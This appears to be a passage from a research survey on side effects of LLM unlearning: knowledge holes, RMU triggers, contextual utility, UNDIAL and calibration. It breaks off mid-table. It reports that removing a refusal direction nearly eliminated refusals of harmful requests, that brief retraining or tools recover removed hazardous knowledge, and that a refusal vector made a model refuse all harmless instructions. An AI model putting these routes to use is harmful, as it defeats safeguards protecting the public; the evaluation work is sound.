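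Good scores on the existing tests don't reliably show that a model will do well at coding, tool use or multi-turn conversation. One wrong character can make a program fail, and a tool may reject a request with a missing bracket, although a judge might not penalize a similar slip in an essay. In a conversation, each reply depends on the earlier ones, so a mistake in the second turn can still cause errors in the tenth. AlpacaEval wouldn't detect such errors because it ends after the first reply.

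## Harmless questions the model can no longer answer

Every test described so far uses a fixed list of questions, so a model can do well and still fail on harmless questions that aren't on the list. Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, searched for such questions and called them knowledge holes.

### Four conditions and a borderline case

A question is a knowledge hole if it meets four conditions:

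1. It is a valid, well-formed question.
2. The original model answers it well.
3. The unlearned model answers it badly.
4. The forget set does not contain the information needed to answer it.

The first condition excludes nonsense prompts that no model could answer sensibly, and the second excludes facts the original model never learned. The fourth, which is the hardest to apply, excludes knowledge the developer meant to remove.

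In one example, Ko and colleagues asked how virology relates to fields such as molecular biology and medicine. They tested the version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had released after removing biosecurity knowledge with RMU. Its reply began "In- Nomen, the ac (A) to" and scored 1 out of 10, while the original model's answer scored at least 7.

The question clearly meets the first three conditions. Whether it meets the fourth depends on what counts as the forget set. RMU's forget text comes from biomedical papers, which contain a lot of harmless background. GPT-4o mini checked each candidate question against the forget set, and this one passed. But Ko and colleagues describe that set as 200 texts sampled from a larger collection. If the check covered only the sample, another paper in the collection could explain how virology relates to medicine. The purpose of the unlearning is a better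 test than the exact data, and by that test losing the answer counts as damage, because it would give an attacker nothing useful.

The fourth condition can also hide damage. If the forget set happens to define COVID-19, a patient's harmless question about what COVID-19 is can't count as a knowledge hole. For RMU, the validity and overlap checks cut one set of candidates from 1,000 to 105. Some of the rejected questions were probably harmless ones that the model could no longer answer.

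### Searching near the forget set and beyond it

The first search starts from keywords. A language model reads a text from the forget set, picks out several terms and writes a harmless question about each. A text about explosives might mention potassium nitrate, so one question might be about its uses in farming. Ko and colleagues took four terms from each of 50 harmful texts and five from each of the 200 biology texts. They call these questions adjacent. This search doesn't use the unlearned model, so it doesn't favour questions which that model fails.

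The second search does. It uses reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error, to train another language model, called the policy, to write questions that the unlearned model answers badly:

1. The policy reads a seed question and writes a new one. The seeds include the adjacent questions and others that come from the retain set.
2. The unlearned model answers the new question.
3. GPT-4o mini judges both. An invalid question earns 0, and a valid question with a gibberish answer earns 10. Other valid questions earn more the worse the answer is.
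4. The policy earns extra for questions that differ from earlier ones in wording and meaning, and for keeping its choices varied. It loses reward for drifting too far from the model it started as.
5. Training makes the policy more likely to write questions that earned a high total, and the cycle repeats.

Ko and colleagues kept every question that earned a 10 from the judge at any point in training. They removed invalid questions and those answerable from the forget set, then removed near-duplicates. Finally, they cut each set to a size that made it about as varied as the adjacent questions. For RMU, this reduced 1,627 questions to 359 and then to 75.

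The judge isn't given the original model's answer, so the search doesn't enforce the second condition. The original model averaged 7.7 out of 10 on the questions found for RMU, but only about 6 on those found for the other three methods. Some of the questions for those three methods are therefore weak examples of lost knowledge.

### Results for four methods

Three of the methods, GAKL, NPOGD and a version of LLMU, were meant to stop Mistral-7B-Instruct from giving harmful answers about subjects such as drugs and weapons. GAKL is gradient ascent with a KL penalty on the retain set, and NPOGD is NPO with ordinary training on the retain set. This version of LLMU combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retain set, and also trains the model to give irrelevant replies to harmful prompts. RMU was tested on a different base model and with a different forget set, so its figures aren't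 directly comparable with the others.

The last two columns show how many answers got the lowest score, 1 out of 10, which usually means an incomplete or nonsensical reply.

| Method | MMLU, before and after | MT-Bench, before and after | Adjacent questions, lowest score | Searched-for questions, lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU | 0.535 / 0.512 | 6.70 / 5.08 | 38.5% | 89.4% |
| GAKL | 0.535 / 0.516 | 6.70 / 5.49 | 75.2% | 89.4% |
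| NPOGD | 0.535 / 0.536 | 6.70 / 6.04 | 31.7% | 82.3% |
| RMU | 0.585 / 0.574 | 7.26 / 6.96 | 45.7% | 98.7% |

RMU is the clearest case of a loss that the benchmarks missed. It lowered the model's MMLU score by about one point and its MT-Bench score by 0.3, yet the model's answers to 48 of the 105 adjacent questions got the lowest score, which none had received before unlearning. NPOGD lowered the MT-Bench score but not the MMLU score. LLMU and GAKL each lowered the MT-Bench score by more than a point, so an evaluator should have suspected that something was wrong.

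Much of the damage to answers on adjacent questions may come from the rule for when to stop training. Ko and colleagues trained the three Mistral models until none of their answers to the forget-set prompts counted as harmful. After 600 steps of LLMU, 4 per cent of those answers were still harmful, and only 0.6 per cent of the answers to adjacent questions got the lowest score. By step 740, none of the forget-set answers were harmful, but 38.5 per cent of the answers to adjacent questions got the lowest score.

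The main experiments trained small added matrices. When Ko and colleagues repeated LLMU on all of the model's weights, with three random seeds and three different judges, the failures were fewer but still common. Between 21 and 24 per cent of adjacent questions and 58 to 61 per cent of searched-for questions got the lowest score, while MT-Bench barely moved. The judges agreed closely, but scores varied widely between unlearning runs, with an average of 5.24 on adjacent questions and a standard deviation of 2.05. The published p-value of 0.016 for the fall from 7.33 matches a test that treats the nine results as independent, although they came from only three unlearned models. If each model counts once, chance could plausibly explain the fall.

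### What 98.7 per cent means

The 98.7 per cent for RMU is 74 questions out of 75. Ko and colleagues had kept those 75 because the unlearned model answered them with gibberish during the search, so a figure close to 100 per cent was almost guaranteed. The result shows that a search can find such failures, but not how often users would encounter them.

An early LLMU checkpoint, taken after 400 steps, scored 6.5 on MT-Bench against the original model's 6.7, and none of its answers to the adjacent questions got the lowest score. The search still found a set of questions on which this checkpoint averaged 1.7 out of 10. Running the same search on the original model would show how low it can push scores without unlearning.

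The figure also covers a narrow range of subjects. The questions found for RMU are mostly about viruses, vaccines and related research, so they don't show that the model failed on unrelated topics. The searches against the other three models were much broader, covering cooking, law, folklore and entertainment. The GAKL model repeated the word "here" when asked how to tell whether a mushroom is edible. The NPOGD model couldn't explain how to catch a butterfly.

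### Estimating how often users would meet a hole

To estimate how often unlearning causes these failures, an evaluator would have to choose the questions without looking at the unlearned model's answers. Logged conversations would be a good source if they resemble the questions the model will get. The evaluator would ask the original and unlearned models each question several times, since answers vary, and count the cases where only the unlearned model fails.

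Even a large sample can miss rare failures. If a model answers $n$ randomly chosen questions without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95 per cent confidence. Ruling out rates above 1 in 1,000 would therefore take about 3,000 answers without a failure. Even if MT-Bench's 80 conversations were a random sample of real use, a perfect result would be consistent with a failure rate of about 1 in 27.

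It is often cheaper to divide questions into kinds and test each kind separately. The overall rate is then

$$\text{failure rate} = \sum_k w_k h_k$$

where $w_k$ is the share of users' questions that are of kind $k$ and $h_k$ is the share of those that the unlearned model fails. Suppose one question in 200 resembled RMU's adjacent set. At a failure rate of 45.7 per cent, those questions alone would spoil about one conversation in 440 if each conversation had one question. A general chatbot's developer might accept that, but a service for medical students would get far more such questions.

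Ling and colleagues measured a second value of $h_k$, besides the one from adjacent questions, by placing a WMDP question before an ordinary MMLU question and scoring only the answer to the MMLU question. Zephyr's accuracy fell from 55.9 per cent before unlearning to 29.5 per cent after RMU, which is close to guessing, although the unlearned model still scored 56.5 per cent on the same kind of question alone. A short cue that sounded hazardous lowered accuracy much less, from 53.1 to 50.2 per cent. The failure rate for questions near the forgotten subject therefore depends heavily on how the prompt touches on that subject.

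Measured losses can also be much smaller on test materials that weren't chosen to expose failures. On *PreUnlearn*'s multiple-choice test, accuracy outside the forget set fell by only about three points, though such a test can miss failures that appear when the model writes its own answers.

### Two attempts at repair

Ko and colleagues tried to repair the LLMU model in two ways. First, they briefly trained the unlearned model on the questions it had failed, using either ordinary training or a KL penalty. Second, they added the failed questions to the retain set, ran unlearning on the original model again, searched for new holes and repeated the process. Each round used 600 questions from the search, 100 adjacent ones and 117 from TruthfulQA.

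| Model | Harmful answers | Adjacent questions, lowest score | Newly found questions, lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU, no repair | 0% | 38.5% | 89.4% |
| Brief training, ordinary loss | 10% | 0% | 65.5% |
| Brief training, KL penalty | 90% | 0% | 15.0% |
| New retain set, round 1 | 0% | 8.1% | 87.1% |
| New retain set, round 2 | 0% | 65.2% | 94.9% |
| New retain set, round 3 | 0% | 27.6% | 91.7% |

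Brief training restored the model's ability to answer adjacent questions but also brought harmful answers back. With the KL penalty, the training almost completely reversed the unlearning, even though the training questions were harmless. The model must have kept most of the harmful knowledge and stopped expressing it.

After each change to the retain set, unlearning again ran until harmful answers reached zero. But every new search found more harmless questions the model could no longer answer, and the model did worse on adjacent questions after the second round than with no repair. LLMU's results vary so much between runs that chance may account for part of these changes.

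The retain set didn't fully protect even the questions in it. After the first round, the average score on the 600 questions found by the search rose only from 1.1 to 2.2. The 100 adjacent questions improved more, from 3.4 to 6.1. Ko and colleagues suggest predicting, before unlearning starts, which harmless knowledge is at risk, so that developers can protect it from the beginning.

### Why harmless questions fail

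One reason a model loses answers to harmless questions is that those questions are close to the forget set. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) compares answers before and after unlearning and finds that they change most on retained examples whose internal representations are closest to those of the forget set.

A single word can bring a harmless question too close to the text a model was trained to forget. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (Dang, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that an attacker plants in a model. RMU steers the model's activations on the forgotten text toward a random vector. That text also contains words that people use in harmless questions, so the model learns to link those words with the vector. When one of them appears in a question, it can shift the activations toward the vector, and the later layers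 then produce a wrong or meaningless answer.

Their theory also suggests why the same word might ruin one answer and leave another intact. If the word shifts the activations by a small random amount with variance $\eta$, the output changes by a random amount with covariance

$$\eta\, J^{\top} J$$

where $J$ measures how strongly the output depends on the activations. A question whose answer is sensitive to small changes is therefore at greater risk. The derivation assumes that the shifts average out to zero. That is a strong assumption for RMU, which aims at one fixed vector, although the shifts they measured did look roughly centred on zero along the two main directions of variation.

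An example from Ling and colleagues fits the trigger account. Their RMU model correctly named chlorophyll as the pigment that makes plants green, but it wrote "This is a saaaa" when the question followed a preface that mentioned biosecurity.

Ling and colleagues also tested whether the direction in which unlearning moves activations matters. Their method, RA², moves activations on text to be forgotten toward those the model produces on ordinary text. When they reversed the direction, MMLU and WMDP scores hardly changed, but accuracy on MMLU questions that followed a WMDP question fell from 43 to 24 per cent. Both versions achieved similar forgetting, so the change in direction caused the extra damage, not stronger forgetting. Even the better version stayed well below the original model's 55.9 per cent, and this test does not show whether any method could avoid the rest of the loss.

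Triggers are also a security problem, because someone can craft a forgetting request whose damage spreads to ordinary users. However, *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) says existing work on collateral damage mainly concerns quality and evaluation.

Unlearning may also damage answers to harmless requests that share phrasing, rather than a subject, with the forget set. In *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models*, You, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested models that take both images and text. Their requests applied patterns from the forget-set answers, such as step-by-step instructions or the phrase "fill A with B", to harmless topics like cooking. After RMU, the average quality of LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers fell from 7.17 to 1.47 out of 10. Its score on MM-Vet, a general test of questions about images, rose slightly, but its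 score on VizWiz, another standard test, fell from 39.6 to 31.7.

That experiment doesn't prove that the patterns caused the failures, because the model may have lost the ability to write longer answers of any kind. Only a comparison with harmless requests that lack the patterns could rule this out. A repair that protects the patterns from unlearning restored quality to 7.07 on LLaVA while keeping harmful answers at zero, but on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, it raised the share of harmful answers from 17 to 80 per cent.

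### Behaviour that changes with the target vector

If the random vector in RMU causes some of the damage, a different vector should change the model in a different way. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond forgetting* by replacing the random vector with one that represents a concept such as truthfulness or refusal. To find the vector, they trained a simple classifier to tell apart activations from prompts with and without the concept. They then made the model unlearn WMDP's biology and cybersecurity material by adding this vector to its activations on forget text.

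With the refusal vector, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused all the harmless instructions in the test, up from 3.8 per cent. With a random vector, it refused 4.8 per cent. The refusal vector lowered the model's MMLU score only from 63.8 to 62.5 per cent. The instructions came from Alpaca, a general collection unrelated to bioweapons or hacking, so a change that training applied only to forget text had spread to almost everything users might ask.

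Other vectors also had side effects. A vector for positive sentiment cut Zephyr's accuracy on negative film reviews from 82.5 to 43.9 per cent, because the model called many of them positive. A vector for naming a country's capital raised accuracy on that task from 24.6 to 69 per cent when the prompt didn't explain the task, but the model then failed every question about antonyms. Removing the refusal direction instead of adding it cut Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusals of harmful requests from 98.1 to 1.9 per cent.

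Most of these effects were deliberate, so they show what representation misdirection can do rather than what it usually does. In high dimensions, a random vector is nearly perpendicular to any particular concept vector, so it is unlikely to produce such a specific change, but it can still do general damage. After unlearning with a random vector, Mistral-7B gave an answer that was neither "positive" nor "negative" for 93.2 per cent of the positive reviews, which the original model had never done. MMLU fell by eight points, a noticeable drop but too small to indicate a failure that large.

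### Predicting and detecting side effects

*PreUnlearn* tries to predict the damage before any unlearning. It builds 100 forget sets from Wikipedia passages on ten topics and measures how much unlearning each set raises perplexity on the others. It then trains a predictor using only features of the texts, such as their length and the distance between the two sets' average embeddings. That distance was the strongest single signal, and more distant text was damaged less.

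The predictor's accuracy is uncertain. Rank correlations between predicted and measured damage reach 0.93 in the main results, but range from 0.54 to 0.59 in a control experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Even the lower correlations could help a developer decide which subjects to test first, but they would not identify individual questions that the model will fail. The predictor also estimates perplexity, so its predictions may not hold for written answers.

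MNEME compares a model's internal activations before and after unlearning. In *Reviving Your MNEME*, Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran the original and unlearned models on the same 200 million tokens of general text. They trained a network similar to CRISP's sparse autoencoders to describe both models' activations with one shared list of features. If a feature contributes much more to the original model's activations than to the unlearned model's, unlearning has probably weakened it. Another language model reads the passages that activate each feature most strongly, describes the feature and assigns it a subject such as chemistry or religion.

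After RMU removed WMDP knowledge from three models, MNEME was 92 to 98 per cent accurate at identifying the MMLU subjects on which the models had got worse. Choosing subjects at random was 47 per cent accurate. MNEME doesn't need the forget set, which is useful to an outside auditor, but it does need access to the models' activations.

Researchers have so far checked MNEME only against damage that MMLU can detect. To show that it finds knowledge holes, they would need to test whether the weakened features point to questions that the model can't answer in writing even though its MMLU score holds steady. Kassem and colleagues also caution that the method finds correlations and can't establish that a weakened feature caused a particular failure. For now, it may be most useful for choosing the subjects of a written test, which would show whether the model can still answer questions about them.

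## Using forgotten knowledge when the prompt supplies it

Suppose a company removes a patient's medical record from its chatbot's weights at her request. She later pastes the record into a chat and asks when her next vaccination is due. The chatbot should be able to answer from the pasted text, even though it should no longer remember the record. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (Peng, Afshar and colleagues, 2026) calls this contextual utility, the ability to use forgotten knowledge when the prompt supplies it. A student relies on the same ability when she pastes in a chapter of an unlearned novel and asks who is narrating.

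Contextual utility is easy to confuse with other things a model can do with the same record:

| Behaviour | How to test it | What unlearning should do |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Ask about the record without supplying it | Remove it |
| Contextual utility | Ask with the record in the prompt | Preserve it |
| General reading comprehension | Ask about another patient's record, supplied in the prompt | Preserve it |
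| Relearning | Train the model on the record again, then ask without supplying it | Make it difficult |

Relearning changes the weights, so the knowledge stays available in later chats, whereas pasting a record into the prompt leaves the weights unchanged. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that a little further training can restore unlearned knowledge, even if the training text is harmless and unrelated.

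A loss of general reading comprehension would lower contextual utility too. In *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not*, Takashiro, Kojima and colleagues (2024) found that a form of gradient ascent lowered Llama 2 7B's score from 43.6 to 32.3 on RACE, a multiple-choice test about supplied passages. Their own method addresses a different problem, training a model to withhold a fact when the prompt marks it as one to forget.

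### The same questions with and without the answer

Peng and colleagues made two open chat models, Google's Gemma-2B-IT and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, forget 5 per cent of the TOFU benchmark, or 200 questions about ten invented authors. They used gradient ascent, GradDiff, NPO, DPO, RMU and UNDIAL (described below). They asked the models each question directly, then asked it again with the benchmark's answer in the prompt and an instruction to answer from that text.

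They scored replies with ROUGE-L and with an LLM judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which gave 1 to a reply with the same essential facts as the reference and 0 to any other. A human annotator agreed with the judge on 97.5 per cent of 120 replies. Training ran for 20 passes through the data instead of TOFU's usual five. This gave every method time to cause forgetting, but methods with no stopping point could also do more damage.

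On Gemma, the six methods lowered contextual performance by 15.5 to 100 per cent. On Qwen, UNDIAL did little harm, and the other five methods lowered contextual performance by 13.4 to 100 per cent. If these percentages refer to judge scores, both original models must have scored about 0.97.

RMU had the best results on the usual measures. Neither RMU model could answer the forgotten questions directly, and they scored 0.60 (Gemma) and 0.59 (Qwen) on model utility. But when the prompt contained the answer, the judge scored RMU only 0.00 on Gemma and 0.05 on Qwen. RMU also did well on the written tests that Fan and colleagues ran, but those tests don't cover the forgotten subject.

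The table shows judge scores on Gemma. It includes SimNPO and PDU, a constrained-optimization method, from a supplementary experiment.

| Method | Answer not supplied (lower is better) | Answer supplied (higher is better) | Model utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.42 |
| PDU | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| RMU | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| DPO | 0.14 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| NPO | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
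| SimNPO | 0.38 | 0.94 | 0.58 |
| UNDIAL | 0.39 | 0.82 | 0.54 |

Methods that removed knowledge more thoroughly generally left models worse at using the supplied answer. Models trained with SimNPO and UNDIAL kept most of their contextual utility but could still answer more than a third of the questions unaided. Peng and colleagues note that UNDIAL's unaided score is higher than that of a model retrained only on the other authors, so some of its advantage probably comes from incomplete forgetting.

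Plain gradient ascent also scored nearly zero with the answer supplied, but it had reduced the model's general utility to almost nothing, so this was expected. RMU's utility was the highest in the table, which suggests its failure is specific to the forgotten material. Asking the RMU model about passages on the retained authors, supplied in the prompt, would test this directly.

### One question, six answers

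One question asked how the invented author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti brings his native Kuwait into his French-focused writings. The supplied text said that he uses elements of Middle Eastern culture and his experiences of growing up in Kuwait City. The Gemma models replied as follows:

| Method | Reply | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| UNDIAL | Names both the culture and the childhood experiences | yes |
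| NPO | Starts correctly, then credits "the quality of his Gulf-Fieber" | no |
| DPO | "patrie", French for "homeland" | no |
| RMU | "den" over and over | no |
| GradDiff | Pieces of the right phrase among stray symbols | no |
| Gradient ascent | One symbol over and over | no |

A user would notice most of these failures at once, but NPO's are more misleading. When the supplied text said that another author, Hina Ameen, grew up in Karachi, the NPO model wrote that she grew up in Tokyo and explained how Japan's geology had shaped her work. UNDIAL also failed on that question, naming Karachi correctly but adding an invented detail about her mother's profession.

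### Why the damage extends to supplied text

To answer from a pasted passage, a model has to give the right words a high probability. Gradient ascent and NPO train it to give those words a low probability after the same question. The training examples never include the passage, so nothing in the loss limits the penalty to prompts without it. The retain loss does little to limit the penalty because it covers other authors.

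As a simplified example, suppose the model is choosing between "Karachi" and "Tokyo". Its memory gives "Karachi" a 5-logit lead, and a passage in the prompt adds 6. Unlearning changes only the contribution from memory.

| Model | Lead from memory | Chance of "Karachi" without the passage | Chance of "Karachi" with the passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 99% | almost 100% |
| Pushed moderately | −2 | 12% | 98% |
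| Pushed without limit | −10 | 0.005% | 2% |

Both unlearned models have mostly forgotten the fact, but only the one with the moderate penalty can still use it when the prompt supplies it. Memory and context don't add up this neatly in real models, but the example shows how a penalty larger than forgetting requires can outweigh the evidence in the prompt.

RMU impairs the model's ability to process a passage about a forgotten author, even when the prompt supplies it. The passage closely resembles the forget text, so the model's activations on it also shift toward the random vector. The later layers then receive noise instead of the passage's content.

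Tests with much less forgotten text in the prompt support this account. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) describes an RMU model that wrote gibberish for all ten harmless questions containing the capitalized word "Challenger", which suggests that the word alone had become a trigger. In *Position* (2024), replacing one wrong MMLU option with a phrase related to the forget set lowered RMU's accuracy nearly to chance. *BLUR* (2025) found that gradient ascent and NPO were relatively robust to a similar insertion, though it used different forget sets. This difference between methods fits the earlier result that RMU lost all of its contextual utility and NPO lost only part.

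Peng and colleagues give a similar explanation, but they infer it from the loss functions and leave a fuller theoretical analysis to later work. Measuring how RMU changes the activations on a pasted passage would be a stronger test.

### UNDIAL's fixed target

Dong, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *UNDIAL*, avoid the unlimited push by deciding in advance what the unlearned model should predict. For each token $x_t$ of the forget text, they take the original model's logits $u_v$ and subtract a constant $\gamma$ from the logit of the token to be forgotten:

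$$p_{\mathrm{adj}}(v) \propto \exp\left(u_v - \gamma\,\mathbb 1[v = x_t]\right)$$

The indicator $\mathbb 1[v = x_t]$ equals 1 for the token to be forgotten and 0 for every other token. The model is then trained to match this adjusted distribution. If the token originally had a probability of 0.9, $\gamma = 3$ lowers its target to 0.31 and $\gamma = 10$ lowers it to 0.0004. The other tokens keep their relative probabilities, so the model learns to give its own next-best token a higher probability than nonsense tokens.

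UNDIAL's updates shrink as the model approaches the target, and they raise the unlearned token's probability if it falls too low. Gradient ascent has no target at which it stops lowering that probability. Peng and colleagues think UNDIAL does less harm to contextual use because it trains the model toward an alternative without penalizing the old answer indefinitely.

Dong and colleagues tested UNDIAL on passages that GPT-Neo 125M, a small open model, had memorized. They measured the model's writing with MAUVE, which gives generated text a higher score the more it resembles human text. The original model scored 0.718. At settings that roughly halved the memorization, UNDIAL scored 0.674, NPO 0.685 and gradient ascent 0.119. Gradient ascent's average on six question-answering benchmarks fell only slightly, from 0.503 to 0.489, so those benchmarks missed most of the damage.

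UNDIAL's advantage over NPO appeared with stronger unlearning. NPO's MAUVE score fell to 0.026, while UNDIAL's was still 0.437 at $\gamma = 30$, even though UNDIAL had removed more of the memorized text by then. A score of 0.437 is still well below the original, so a fixed target reduces the damage but doesn't prevent it.

### Matching the original model when the answer is supplied

Peng and colleagues repair contextual utility by adding a third loss to the usual forget and retain losses:

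$$\ell_{\mathrm c}(\theta) = \mathbb E_{(q,c)}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(p_\theta(\cdot \mid q,c)\,\Vert\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid q,c)\right)\right]$$

Here $q$ is a forget-set question, $c$ is the text that answers it, and $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ comes from the original model. The term penalizes any difference between the unlearned model's predictions and the original's when the prompt contains the answer. The forget loss still applies when the prompt lacks the answer. This trains the model to treat the two kinds of prompt differently, which the usual objective does not do. A developer can compute the original model's predictions once and store them, so the term adds little computation.

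The table gives judge scores before and after the repair.

| Model and method | Answer supplied | Answer not supplied | Model utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, NPO | 0.81 → 0.98 | 0.19 → 0.25 | 0.57 → 0.57 |
| Gemma, RMU | 0.00 → 0.99 | 0.00 → 0.01 | 0.60 → 0.57 |
| Gemma, UNDIAL | 0.82 → 0.98 | 0.39 → 0.38 | 0.54 → 0.55 |
| Qwen, NPO | 0.84 → 0.95 | 0.14 → 0.20 | 0.60 → 0.61 |
| Qwen, RMU | 0.05 → 0.97 | 0.00 → 0.01 | 0.59 → 0.57 |
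| Qwen, UNDIAL | 0.97 → 0.98 | 0.38 → 0.39 | 0.60 → 0.61 |

The average score with the answer in the prompt rose from 0.54 to 0.98 on Gemma and from 0.62 to 0.97 on Qwen. RMU accounts for three quarters of the gain on Gemma and nearly nine tenths of it on Qwen. The repaired RMU models still fail almost every question when the prompt omits the answer, so a model can forget thoroughly without losing contextual utility.

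The repair weakened NPO's forgetting. On both models, NPO's score without the answer in the prompt rose by 0.06, or about 12 more correct replies out of 200. This was the largest rise Peng and colleagues allowed when choosing the weight of the new term. With RMU, the repair instead lowered model utility by 2 or 3 points. Direct questions also can't show whether training on the supplied answers makes the facts easier to recover through relearning.

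The scores are near-perfect partly because the new term trains the model on the same forget-set questions and supplied answers that the test uses. A fairer test would use different passages from those in training.

### Other forget sets and messier passages

The size of the forget set made little difference to the pattern. When Peng and colleagues had Gemma forget 1, 5 or 10 per cent of the authors, RMU's contextual score always fell to zero, while the scores for NPO and UNDIAL fell noticeably. The repair brought all three close to the ideal score.

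They also used PISTOL, a set of invented contracts in which the same companies appear in both forgotten and retained facts. After Gemma forgot the contracts between two of the companies, its scores with the answer supplied in the prompt were 0.65 for NPO, 0.25 for RMU and 0.95 for UNDIAL. The repair raised all three to 1.00. For a second pair of companies, it raised RMU's score only from 0.00 to 0.80. Every judge score in this experiment is a multiple of 0.05, so each test may have had only about 20 questions.

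They first reworded the supplied answer to one question, then rewrote it so that the model had to piece the author's name together. Both times, the RMU model produced gibberish and the repaired RMU model answered correctly. In larger tests on Gemma, they then implied the answer in a long, partly invented paragraph or placed it beside statements that contradicted it. Each cell gives the judge score before and after the repair.

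| Supplied text | NPO | RMU | UNDIAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 0.81 → 0.98 | 0.00 → 0.99 | 0.82 → 0.98 |
| Long, noisy paragraph | 0.75 → 0.85 | 0.01 → 0.61 | 0.70 → 0.87 |
| One contradicting statement | 0.58 → 0.65 | 0.01 → 0.65 | 0.60 → 0.85 |
| Five contradicting statements | 0.58 → 0.62 | 0.01 → 0.35 | 0.60 → 0.82 |

The repair helped in every case, but the repaired models still scored lower than they did with the plain answer. The results for these passages don't include the original model, so it isn't clear how much of the remaining shortfall comes from unlearning and how much from harder questions.

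The tests with contradicting statements are also hard to interpret as tests of reading. A model that has forgotten an author has little basis for choosing the true statement from six conflicting ones, and a random choice would be right about 17 per cent of the time. The repaired UNDIAL model was right 82 per cent of the time, but it may have retained some of the answers or learned the correct sentences during the repair training. The noisy paragraphs give better evidence that the repair carries over to new text.

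### When reintroduced knowledge defeats the purpose

Peng and colleagues limit their argument to harmless but protected text, such as a user's own records or a copyrighted chapter. A developer who removes hazardous knowledge may want to stop the model from using it even when a prompt supplies it.

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues made this objection in *UnUnlearning* (2024), before anyone had measured contextual utility. They give the example of a model that has forgotten what a tiger is but still knows about cats, size and stripes. If a user describes a tiger as a big, striped cat, the model can reason about tigers again. Removing its knowledge of stripes as well would make this harder, but would also make the model worse at answering questions about zebras.

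The problem remains even if unlearning is perfect, because a model that never saw a concept in training can still learn it from the prompt. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers who want to prevent certain uses must also filter what users send and what the model returns. They exclude unlearning for privacy from this argument.

In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) extend the concern to privacy. In their example, a developer retrains a model without one person's data. Someone then supplies that person's address and demographic details, and the model infers a health condition that the prompt didn't mention, based on what it learned about similar people. By contrast, a patient who asks about her own pasted record gets back only what she supplied, so the privacy objection doesn't apply to her.

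In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can use hazardous knowledge they never learned when the prompt supplies it. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. They asked the models 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on abstracts of biology papers, with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. Missing knowledge doesn't by itself stop a model from using information in the prompt, which suggests that the failures Peng and colleagues found come from the unlearning methods.

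Circuit breaking, the approach behind the RR method listed earlier, instead stopped the filtered models from answering correctly even when the abstract contained the answer. O'Brien and colleagues consider this a useful extra defence, though no model withstood an attack that combined further training with supplied text. They also point out that a model adds limited danger when it only repeats what a person could find with the same search tool. The danger is greater if the model can explain or combine material that the person couldn't use alone.

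Researchers disagree about copyrighted text as well. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools*, used NPO to make Qwen-3-4B forget the Harry Potter books, which lowered its score on questions about them from 37.9 to 9.7. When the model could use tools such as web search, the score rose to 29.8. They treat this recovery as a failure of unlearning and trained the model not to look for or reveal the forgotten facts, which lowered the score to 15.8. They concede that retrieval from a named source isn't always a failure. They are concerned with providers who must prevent disclosure but can't control which tools other developers add.

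In *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) apply a similar standard to TOFU's invented authors. They put retrieved memories in the prompt or let the model search stored pages, and they count any forgotten facts it recovers as leaks, though they want authorized tool use to keep working. An answer based on supplied text about a forgotten author therefore counts as a success in one evaluation and a failure in the other.

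Whether a model's failure to use forgotten knowledge supplied in the prompt is a harmful side effect depends on the developer's stated goal. If the goal is to remove a record from the weights, a model that can't use the record when it appears in the prompt has lost a useful capability. If the goal is to stop the model from disclosing or applying the knowledge, the same failure is part of the protection. Either way, evaluators should report scores with and without the supplied text, because a low score without it doesn't show whether the model can use the text when given it.

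The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes recall of training data from authorized use of text in the prompt. But the weights can't determine who has permission to use that text. A model repaired to read the patient's record will read it just as well for a stranger who has obtained a copy. The system around the model therefore has to control access. For models that companies host themselves, O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping knowledge with both beneficial and harmful uses in a separate database, which the model could consult only when serving trusted users.

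## Calibration, abstention and invented answers

Suppose a stranger who has no copy of a patient's record asks a chatbot what illness the patient has. The chatbot may decline to answer, guess, or describe an illness the patient never had. None of these replies has to reveal the record, so a test that checks only for the true facts counts them all as successes, even though they affect the patient, and anyone who believes the chatbot, very differently.

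Calibration is how closely a model's confidence, stated or implied by its probabilities, matches how often it is right. Abstention is declining to answer for lack of knowledge. A hallucination, or invented answer, is a plausible but false statement that the model presents as fact. Unlearning can change all three without changing accuracy.

### Calibration error with fixed accuracy

To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), an evaluator sorts a model's answers into bins by confidence and compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin. The ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers $n_b$ in each bin:

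$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence in an answer and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026), in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, prefer it as their main measure because it also reflects how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

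Suppose three models give the same answers to 100 questions and get the same 70 right:

| Model | Confidence | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
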